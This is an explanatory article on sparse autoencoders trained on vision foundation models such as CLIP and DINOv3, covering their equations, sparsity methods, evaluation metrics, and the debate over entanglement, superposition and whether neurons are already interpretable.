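# Sparse autoencoder features from vision foundation models: disentanglement, redundancy and downstream use

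## What a sparse autoencoder does with a vision model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one. It turns a vector of, say, a thousand numbers, nearly all of them non-zero, into a list of many thousands of numbers that are nearly all zero. It then rebuilds the original vector from this list as closely as it can. The method became popular for language models in 2023, and researchers have also trained SAEs on vision models since 2024. They find SAEs attractive because the few non-zero entries often seem to stand for things a person can name (a toilet, a stretch of sand, a fish's dorsal fin), even though the SAE is trained without labels.

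### What the vision model outputs

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data so that people can reuse it for many tasks. In vision, the reusable part is usually an image encoder, which turns an image into vectors. Two families of encoder recur in work on SAEs. OpenAI's CLIP learned from images paired with captions. Its training pulls an image's vector towards the vector for its own caption and away from those for other captions. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes their training as teaching a "student" network to match the predictions of a "teacher" network across altered versions of the same image.

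Most of these encoders are Vision Transformers, the architecture that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts the image into square patches, maps the pixels of each patch to a vector, and adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. A stack of layers then updates all these vectors. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions, and a small network that processes each position separately. The vectors keep the same length throughout. The "Large" model has 24 layers, and each vector has 1,024 numbers.

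One can read the activations after any layer. Each small square of the image, or patch, has its own activation vector, called a patch token. The class token summarises the whole image, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues attached their classifier to it. Because attention spans the whole image, a patch token depends on more than its own pixels, so the vector for a plain grey square differs depending on whether the rest of the picture shows an elephant or a wall. DINOv3 also has register tokens, which belong to no position and hold image-level statistics that would otherwise leave artefacts in the patch tokens. The "Large" version with 16-pixel patches, ViT-L/16, has four register tokens, according to *RootQuantV2* (2026), which uses that model to measure plant roots.

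People reuse these vectors because the most demanding part of the work, training the encoder, is already done. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) kept their encoder frozen, meaning that they did not adjust it for any particular task, and still matched or beat specialised systems at detecting objects and labelling regions of an image. One pass through a frozen encoder can serve several tasks. Many of them need only a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained with labels on the frozen features. This matters most where labels are scarce, as in histopathology or satellite imagery. Meta's announcement of the model, *DINOv3* (2025), reports that a version trained on satellite and aerial images estimated tree heights in Kenya with an average error of 1.2 metres, compared with 4.1 metres for DINOv2.

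Nobody has a list of what the 1,024 coordinates mean. A probe can test whether the vector carries information about dorsal fins, but only after someone has thought to look for them and labelled examples. Reading the coordinates one at a time does not help much either, because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. An SAE is an attempt to find a better set of coordinates without deciding beforehand what they should mean.

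### From activation to code and back

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with the standard equations on patch tokens from CLIP and DINOv2. Each activation $x$ is a vector of $d$ numbers, and the SAE turns it into a code with $n$ entries, called latents. The SAE's dictionary is overcomplete, meaning $n$ is larger than $d$.

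The encoder first gives every latent a provisional score:

$$h = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $n \times d$ matrix, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a vector of $n$ offsets, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a vector of length $d$ that serves as the SAE's origin. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ corresponds to one latent, and the score $h_i$ is high when the activation lies far along the direction of row $i$.

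A non-linearity then removes the negative scores:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(h), \qquad z_i = \max(0, h_i)$$

The result $z$ is the code. Latent $i$ is active on this input if $z_i$ is above zero, and $z_i$ is its activation strength.

The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$, column $i$ of the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the decoder direction of latent $i$. The latent adds this vector to the reconstruction, scaled by its activation, so it adds nothing when inactive.

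Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offset vectors, and leaves the vision model alone. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction loss, the sum of squared differences between the original and the rebuilt vector. The second is the sparsity penalty. Since no $z_i$ is negative, $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is just the sum of the activation strengths, and the user sets the coefficient $\lambda$ to decide how heavily that sum counts.

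Without the sparsity penalty, 2,048 latents would be enough to copy a vector of 1,024 numbers exactly, using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. The resulting code would be no easier to read than the original vector. The penalty pushes the SAE to learn directions it can combine, a few at a time, to approximate any activation it is likely to meet, but nothing in the loss requires those directions to correspond to objects, parts or concepts.

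### Five ways to enforce sparsity

The L1 penalty above is the oldest recipe for these SAEs. It silences latents that should be inactive, but it also weakens those that should be active. Suppose a single latent, with a decoder direction of length one, should have strength $a$. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. The penalty can also be halved without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *Jumping Ahead* that the usual way to prevent this is to hold each decoder direction at length one.

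TopK SAEs drop the L1 penalty and instead keep the $k$ highest scores for each input, setting the rest to zero. The user therefore chooses the number of active latents directly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that, on language models, this gives a better reconstruction than ReLU with L1 at the same sparsity.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the rule by keeping the highest $B \times k$ scores across a batch of $B$ inputs, so some inputs get more than $k$ latents and others fewer. After training, one fixed threshold replaces the ranking, since otherwise the code for an image would depend on the other images in its batch. The paper tested the method on language models, where some inputs used a single latent and others more than 80. Images seem likely to be just as uneven. *A suite of Vision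 Sparse Autoencoders*, which gave every CLIP token exactly 32 latents, reports that patches near the edge of the image were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle, presumably because the main objects are in the middle.

JumpReLU SAEs, the subject of *Jumping Ahead*, learn a separate threshold for each latent. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged, which removes the shrinkage. The penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths. A count changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and the method uses an approximate slope near each threshold instead. The user still has to tune $\lambda$ by trial and error.

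Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction loss, so they can be combined with any of the above. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes those latents, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss sums the reconstruction errors from every set. Early latents therefore have to be general, while later ones can specialise. The aim is to prevent feature splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower latents as the dictionary grows.

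### Two numbers that describe a trained SAE

Papers on SAEs nearly always report how sparse the code is and how much of the activation it loses. L0 is the average number of active latents per input. For $N$ inputs with codes $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(N)}$,

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \#\{\, i : z^{(j)}_i \neq 0 \,\}$$

An "input" here is one token, so an SAE on patch tokens with an L0 of 64 can have many more than 64 different latents active across an image. Its L0 is not comparable with that of an SAE on class tokens, which produces one code for the whole image.

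The normalised reconstruction error (NMSE) divides the squared error by the error of a trivial rival that always answers with the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2}{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

An NMSE of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an NMSE of one means that the SAE does no better than predicting the mean activation. For a dictionary of a given size, fewer active latents (a lower L0) generally mean a larger error, so a low NMSE is hard to interpret without the L0.

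A dictionary can also have fewer usable latents than its nominal size suggests, because some stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents in language-model SAEs died when they took no precautions. When they used a better encoder initialization and an extra loss term to revive dead latents, only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead.

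### One run, with its numbers

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from DINOv3 ViT-L/16. They ran ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, through the frozen model, resizing each image to exactly 256 patches. They kept the patch tokens from the last layer and discarded the class and register tokens. Each training example was one patch token, a vector of 1,024 numbers.

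The SAE had 16,384 latents, 16 times the length of the activation. Its two matrices hold about 34 million parameters, roughly a ninth as many as the vision model. Training used 100 million patches, equivalent to about 390,000 images, in batches of 16,384, for about 6,100 updates. Of the variants compared, a Matryoshka SAE with TopK did best. In the chosen run $k$ was 64, so each patch activated 64 latents, or 0.4% of the total.

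On ImageNet images outside the training set, this SAE had an NMSE of 0.207, meaning it kept about 79% of the variation in the activations. Principal component analysis, the classical way to compress such vectors, had an NMSE of 0.288 with 256 components, four times as many active numbers. But it must use the same 256 directions for every patch, whereas the SAE can pick a different 64 each time. A plain ReLU SAE had a lower NMSE of 0.166 but used 379 active latents per patch. A fifth of the variation is still a lot to lose, and the NMSE doesn't show whether the missing part is noise or something a later task would need.

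Someone who repeats this exercise has at least five choices to make, and none of them has a default that everyone accepts.

The first step is to choose which layer's activations to use. Beattie and colleagues found that activations from later layers of DINOv3, and from larger versions of the model, are harder to reconstruct at a given L0.

What a latent can represent depends on the type of token. Patch tokens give a code for every square of the image, so one can map where a latent is active. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) uses class tokens instead, which give one code per image. This is convenient for classification, but it provides no map and far fewer training examples, with only 1.2 million from all of ImageNet.

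An SAE can only learn directions that its training images activate. When Beattie and colleagues applied their ImageNet-trained SAE to ADE20K, a collection of photographed scenes with labelled regions, its reconstruction error (NMSE) rose from 0.207 to 0.274.

Dictionary size and sparsity are the remaining two, and published values vary a good deal.

| | Beattie and colleagues | Olson and colleagues | *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* |
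|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
| Tokens | patch | class | patch and class (257 per image) |
| Latents | 16,384 | 8, 16 or 32 times the activation's length | 65,536 |
| Active per token (TopK) | 64 in the run above | 4 to 256 | 32 |
| Training data | 100 million patches from ImageNet | 1.2 million ImageNet images, three passes | 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million web images |

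These differences make it risky to generalise from one SAE to others. For example, a result for class tokens with 8 active latents may not hold for patch tokens with 128.

### Where the method came from

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural photographs in 1996. They looked for a set of basic elements that could reproduce any small piece of a photograph by adding up a few at a time. The elements they found resembled the patterns to which simple cells in the visual cortex respond. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) credits Olshausen and Field with introducing the unsupervised learning of sparse representations. Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input. A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with a single pass through an encoder, which takes much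 less computation when there are 100 million inputs.

Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder, the ancestor of TopK, in 2013, and also applied it to images. Later work moved from raw data to the representations inside other networks. In 2018 researchers used k-sparse autoencoders to make word embeddings easier to interpret, and in 2023 groups led by Hoagy Cunningham and by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic trained SAEs on the activations of language models and reported latents that people could readily understand. Most of the engineering described above dates from the surge of research that followed, which is why much of the evidence for it comes from text.

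Work on vision models followed within about a year. In 2024 Sukrut Rao and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and built image classifiers from their latents, and others independently tried SAEs on CLIP around the same time. Researchers then applied SAEs to DINOv2 and DINOv3, and some made large claims about them. Stevens and colleagues write that SAEs transform "entangled activation vectors" into sparse ones in which each non-zero element "likely corresponds to a distinct semantic concept".

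That sentence and the ways people use SAEs imply four separate claims about latents. The first is that they are disentangled, so each responds to one factor of the image, where the model's own coordinates mix several. The second is that they are less redundant than those coordinates, meaning that they repeat less of each other's information. The third is that they are salient, meaning that they pick out what a person would point to or what the model's output depends on. The fourth is that they are useful for classifying, measuring or discovering things once the vision model and the SAE are both frozen. Training guarantees none of these properties, because it rewards only low reconstruction error and few active latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent each, by having a latent for every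 possible vector, and that such a dictionary would have no structure.

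## What it means for a visual representation to be entangled

An SAE can disentangle a vision model's activations only if they are entangled to begin with, and people use the word "entangled" loosely. A usable definition needs a list of factors and a list of coordinates. Factors are properties of the image that can vary, such as whether the object is striped, and coordinates are the numbers that make up the representation. A coordinate responds to a factor if changing only that factor changes the coordinate's value. A representation is entangled if one coordinate responds to several factors and one factor affects several coordinates. It is disentangled if no coordinate responds to more than one factor.

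In practice, almost any change to an image moves every coordinate a little, so anyone applying the definition to a real network must pick a threshold below which a response doesn't count. An entangled code can still hold complete information about every factor, but no single coordinate gives the value of one factor.

Whether a representation counts as entangled depends on both the coordinates used to read it and the factors used to describe the images. Rotating the coordinates or choosing different factors can sometimes turn an entangled code into a disentangled one without changing the network. Much of the disagreement about real networks comes from differences in these choices.

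### Three factors in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, while the images vary in three factors: striped, red and round. Each factor has its own direction of length one, and the directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2},\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -0.87)$$

(The letter is the one used for decoder directions, because these are the directions an ideal SAE would learn.) If $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the strengths of the three factors in an image, the activation is $x = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + s_3 d_3$. Written out by coordinate, that is

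$$x_1 = s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_3, \qquad x_2 = 0.87\,(s_2 - s_3)$$

With every strength at either zero or one, there are eight possible images.

| Object | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 0 | 0 |
| striped | 1 | 0 |
| red | -0.5 | 0.87 |
| round | -0.5 | -0.87 |
| striped and red | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| striped and round | 0.5 | -0.87 |
| red and round | -1 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

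The coordinate $x_1$ responds to all three factors, and $x_2$ responds to red and round. The code is therefore entangled even though each factor has its own direction.

Rotating the axes doesn't help. A factor moves a single coordinate only if its direction lies along an axis. The axes are at right angles, so two directions 120 degrees apart cannot both lie along them, and at least two of the three factors will always move both coordinates.

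Another way to measure redness is to project the activation onto $d_2$. This gives $x \cdot d_2 = s_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_3$, so a plain red object scores 1 but a striped red one scores only 0.5. This effect is usually called interference. An object with all three factors even has the same activation as an object with none. The activation's two numbers cannot determine the three strengths without a further assumption, such as that few factors are present at once.

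*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses much the same illustration, with three colours in two dimensions. Such examples assume that the vectors for different factors add up, and that a stronger factor means a longer vector along the same line. Both assumptions can fail. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending on its length when added to the activations. Hewitt also found two vectors that each promoted one task but whose sum promoted an unrelated third. Since Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, the result shows that a direction need not stand for one factor, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

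### Four things that resemble entanglement

A code is distributed if one factor changes several coordinates. For example, a code with four coordinates is distributed if two respond only to stripes and two only to redness. It is not entangled, because each coordinate has one meaning. An SAE's code can look like this when a concept has split into several narrower latents.

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, but it can be hard to tell whether those things are unrelated. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a case where the term clearly applies, in which the input features are independent random variables that don't interact in the process that generates the data, and one neuron represents a combination of them. Features in photographs rarely meet these conditions. A neuron that responds to wheels and headlights might be mixing two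 unrelated features or detecting cars. A code can also contain a polysemantic neuron without being entangled. If a neuron responds to both stripes and redness, and nothing else in the code responds to either, then the code has merged the two factors and no change of coordinates will separate them.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why coordinates mix factors, so the term should not also be used for the mixing itself. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot give them all orthogonal directions. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three other possible causes of apparent mixing: orthogonal features that don't line up with the neurons, features that are not directions at all, and compositional codes without separate features. In the first case, for example, stripes might have the direction (0.71, 0.71) and redness the direction (0.71,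 -0.71). Each coordinate then responds to both factors, so the code is entangled, but because the directions are orthogonal, a 45-degree rotation separates the factors perfectly. The three-factor code instead needs a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions.

Factors that merely occur together in the data are easy to mistake for entangled ones. Suppose 80% of the round objects in a dataset are red, compared with 20% of the other objects, and a coordinate equals one for red objects and zero for everything else. Its average is 0.8 on round objects and 0.2 on the rest, which would suggest that it responds to roundness. Comparing a green ball with a green cube would show that it doesn't, which is why the definition says "and nothing else in the image". Collections of photographs seldom contain such matched pairs. Co-occurrence can also cause real entanglement. If every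 red object in the training data were round, training would give the network no reason to separate redness from roundness.

### Why real coordinates mix factors

The best-known mixed neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported that it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, became the leading explanation for such neurons. The world contains far more kinds of thing than a layer has neurons, but any one photograph contains only a few of them. If cats and cars seldom appear together, they can share a neuron with little loss, because the activity of other neurons can indicate which is present.

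In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, using a network small enough to inspect completely. It had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network learned to represent only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, until all five pointed towards the corners of a pentagon. The experiment establishes that superposition can improve reconstruction, and that it does so because the features are rare. It does not establish whether large image encoders also use superposition.

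*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts. The SAEs also found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had identified among the neurons. These results are consistent with superposition, but they are equally consistent with the curve detectors having their own directions that don't line up with neurons, since an SAE can find those too.

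Transformers give a strong reason to expect such misalignment. The vectors that run through a Vision Transformer form what researchers call the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds its output back to it. Layers read it by multiplying the vector $x$ by a matrix $W$. Now rotate the whole stream, replacing $x$ with $Qx$ for some rotation $Q$, and replace each reading matrix with $WQ^{\top}$. Since

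$$(WQ^{\top})(Qx) = Wx$$

each layer receives exactly what it received before. If one also rotates whatever the layers write back, the new network computes the same function as the old one, with completely different coordinates. CLIP's training has the same symmetry at its output, because it compares an image vector $u$ with a caption vector $v$ by their dot product, and $(Qu)\cdot(Qv) = u \cdot v$. The training objective therefore has no preference for axes that match stripes or redness over any others. The symmetry is not perfect in practice. Normalisation layers rescale coordinates individually, and common training algorithms also adjust their step sizes one parameter at a time, so some axes can end up special.

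Elhage and colleagues say that a representation has a "privileged basis" when the architecture encourages features to line up with its coordinates. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the hidden units of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the small network in each transformer layer, rather than the numbers in the transformer's embedding. Neurons have a privileged basis because the MLP applies a non-linear function to each one separately, so rotating them before that step changes the result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues more generally that the architecture determines the coordinate axes while training determines the feature directions, so the two need not match.

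Mixed coordinates are therefore expected in CLIP or DINOv3 even if the network has enough dimensions to give each factor its own, so finding them is not evidence for superposition. Rotating the representation also does not make a linear probe less accurate, because applying the same rotation to the probe's weights gives the same output.

### Cammarata's case that the neurons were never tangled

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew its interpretation of InceptionV1. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the network's illegible late layers to architectural problems that made those layers "overflow" and to weak tools for studying neurons, which made the layers look messier than they were. When researchers first examined the last layer, they found almost no neurons they could interpret. Cammarata added architectural improvements that others had developed to help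 deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data. In the improved version, 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons were easily interpretable.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Superposition predicts instead that a network with limited capacity will represent unrelated things with the same neuron.

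雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes a more drastic reduction. Cammarata cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten were interpretable. One "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two neurons for round shapes replaced a finer set. This striking result is a weaker test of superposition than it looks, because Elhage and colleagues' model packs features together when they are rare, and curves and circles appear in most photographs. Reducing a later layer, where neurons respond to rarer things such as particular breeds of dog, would test the hypothesis more strictly.

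According to 雷峰网, Cammarata's team also reinterpreted the well-known cat-and-car neuron. They looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it, and kept the synthetic images used to probe it closer to real ones. They found that the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the fronts of cars excite it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it.

The circuit that introduced superposition in *Zoom In* is also in doubt. It seemed to show the network storing a car feature across unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing uses that combination of neurons. The supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects facing the camera, which include both cars and dogs. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published another circuit with this apparent structure.

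Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing and then learns to detect others, each related to the one before. For example, a language-model neuron that began by detecting "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron looks arbitrary to someone who examines it only at the end of training.

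Whether this neuron counts as entangled depends on which factors one cares about. It is a good coordinate if the factors include V shapes and roundness, but if they include cats and cars, it still responds to both, as it did in 2020, and can't be used alone to count cars. Cammarata's reinterpretation makes the neuron easier to understand but no more selective. It also carries a risk that the older reading did not, because a patient observer can find something in common among almost any set of images. A description like "V shape" is trustworthy when it predicts the neuron's response to images that nobody consulted in writing it.

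Cammarata presents the work as an informal essay and a working hypothesis, and warns against treating any single "cleanliness" score as precise, because the score depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

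The replies that report measurements concern language models, and they support a milder version of the thesis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, wrote short descriptions of neurons in one large model. From a description alone, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A description based on a common thread found after the fact would struggle to pass this test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the model's output instead of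 what activates them, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Even if each neuron is legible, a model may use too many of them to read. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised their model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same tolerance for added loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

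### From neurons to embeddings

People who reuse CLIP or DINOv3 take the residual stream at or near the end of the network rather than the neurons. Every neuron in the layers before that point has added something to this stream, which is a vector of 1,024 numbers in the "Large" Vision Transformer. That model has 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in total. Even if Cammarata is right about every one of them, their output directions cannot all be orthogonal, because a 1,024-dimensional space has room for only 1,024 orthogonal directions.

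The same is true in the three-factor example. If three neurons respond only to striped, red and round respectively, and write along $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the neurons are disentangled but the two-number embedding is just as entangled as before.

The count of 98,304 overstates how crowded the residual stream is, since many neurons presumably write along similar directions and later layers may cancel what earlier ones wrote. But researchers who have considered the stream and the neurons separately tend to locate the problem in the stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained transformer but none in its MLP neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream and partly because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference. Turner, Wu and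 Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, regard neurons as polysemantic, but add that even a perfect set of features would have to pass through the low-dimensional stream, where unrelated features would interfere. Both arguments come from work on language models, but Vision Transformers have the same arrangement of MLP layers and residual stream.

InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, has no residual stream, and the embedding people reuse from it is an average of its last-layer neurons across the image. Cammarata's result therefore applies to the embedding of an improved InceptionV1, provided the improvements keep this structure. Some convolutional encoders may well have embeddings that a person can interpret directly, and an SAE would add less to those.

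*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a more direct comparison for Vision Transformers, using a blind test on SAEs trained on the residual stream. Raters judged whether each of 640 visualisations per layer was interpretable. The visualisations were drawn at random from SAE latents and from raw neurons (apparently the stream's own coordinates). The researchers first did the rating themselves, then repeated it with 16 people who were not experts in the field. Both groups found the latents significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

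Cammarata also found, as 雷峰网 relays, that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons, so some of them may be artefacts of the SAE. That result seems to conflict with the blind ratings, but both can be true. InceptionV1's neurons have a privileged basis and a transformer's stream mostly lacks one, so SAE features could easily be better than the stream's coordinates but worse than a convolutional network's neurons. The blind ratings are a good reason not to read a Vision Transformer's embedding one coordinate at a time. They can't establish whether superposition is the cause, because raters would have had the same preference if the network had fewer than 1,024 factors and an arbitrary rotation.

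## Why sparsity is expected to separate the mixed factors

In the three-factor example, infinitely many combinations of striped, red and round give the same activation. The case for sparse autoencoders is that most of these combinations involve more factors than necessary, so the one with the fewest active factors is probably the true one. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. An activation is a sum of factor directions, each scaled by how strongly its factor is present.
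2. Only a few of the possible factors are present in any one input.
3. The directions are distinct enough that one small set of them cannot imitate another.
4. Training an SAE finds these directions, and its encoder then finds the right code for each activation in a single step.
5. The directions correspond to factors that people care about.

Premises 1 to 3 describe the vision model's activations and together amount to the linear representation hypothesis. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states this hypothesis as three conditions: there are many more directions than the activation has dimensions, no two directions are close to parallel, and every activation combines at most $k$ directions. If the hypothesis holds, finding the factors means finding the right dictionary of directions.

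### How the penalty chooses a code

Suppose an SAE has already learned the three directions of the example, and an object is striped with strength 0.8 but neither red nor round. Its activation is $0.8\,d_1$. Because $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$, adding the same amount $t$ to all three strengths changes nothing:

$$(0.8 + t)\,d_1 + t\,d_2 + t\,d_3 = 0.8\,d_1$$

The codes (0.8, 0, 0) and (1.0, 0.2, 0.2) therefore both rebuild the activation perfectly, so their reconstruction loss is the same. The L1 penalty is lower for the first code because it is proportional to the sum of the strengths, $0.8 + 3t$. Among non-negative codes, this sum is smallest at $t = 0$, which gives the correct code, (0.8, 0, 0).

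The ban on negative strengths also matters. If the object is both striped and red with strength 0.8, its activation is $0.8\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_2 = -0.8\,d_3$. A code that allowed negative strengths could describe it as (0, 0, -0.8), the opposite of round, with a penalty of 0.8. The correct code, (0.8, 0.8, 0), has a penalty of 1.6. An SAE's ReLU rules out the negative code, and the correct code has the lowest penalty of those that remain.

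Sparsity fails in this example when all three factors are present. Strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) give the same activation as (0.4, 0.2, 0), but the second set has the lower sparsity penalty. The resulting code leaves out the roundness but still reconstructs the activation perfectly, so the omission does not increase the reconstruction error.

### Factors that always appear together

Now suppose that every striped object in the training images is also red, and to the same degree. An SAE could use two latents for these objects, one along $d_1$ and one along $d_2$, with a total sparsity penalty of 1.6. It could also use a single latent along $d_1 + d_2$. That vector has length one, so the single latent needs a strength of only 0.8, which halves the penalty for the same reconstruction.

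The same holds if the two directions are at right angles. Their sum then has length 1.41, and a merged latent needs a strength of 1.13, which is still less than 1.6. TopK also favours merging, because it frees a place in the code for another latent. Sparsity therefore pushes an SAE to merge two factors that always occur together, even if the vision model gives each its own direction.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare separating factors to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might save effort with the word "sidewalktree", but would then struggle to describe a tree without a sidewalk. Such exceptions are the reason to have separate words. Their theorem on which factors an SAE recovers therefore requires that, for every pair of factors, whenever one is present, the other has at least some fixed chance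 of being absent.

Learning separate latents for two factors requires training images in which the factors vary separately, and changing the sparsity penalty will not make up for a lack of such images. Photographs often fail to meet this requirement. Wheels rarely appear without vehicles, or beaks without birds. Even factors that only sometimes coincide can cause trouble in a large dictionary, which has room for a "striped and red" latent as well as "striped" and "red". The combined latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than the two separate ones together, so the "striped" latent may stop activating on red objects, a form of feature absorption.

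### When the sparse code is unique

How distinct do the directions have to be? The usual measure is the dictionary's coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. A standard theorem of sparse coding guarantees that a code is the sparsest one for its activation, and that no other is equally sparse, if its number of active latents satisfies

$$L_0 < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

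Minimising the L1 norm also finds this code. In the three-factor example, every pair of directions has a cosine of -0.5, so $\mu = 0.5$ and the bound is 1.5, which means the guarantee applies only when one factor is present. With two factors present, an alternative code with a single negative entry exists, as shown above, and only the requirement that strengths be non-negative excludes it.

The guarantee is nearly useless for real SAEs. Among 16,384 directions in 1,024 dimensions, at least one pair must have an absolute cosine of about 0.03 or more. Even a perfectly spaced dictionary would therefore have a bound of about 17 active latents, while the DINOv3 SAE that Beattie and colleagues trained uses 64 per patch. Trained dictionaries are much less evenly spaced. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports coherences of 0.56 to 0.84 for three standard kinds of SAE on DINOv2,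 which puts the bound between 1.4 and 1.1. But the theorem covers the worst case, so two nearly parallel latents are enough to make the bound very low, even if the dictionary's other directions are well separated. A code that exceeds the bound may still be correct, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

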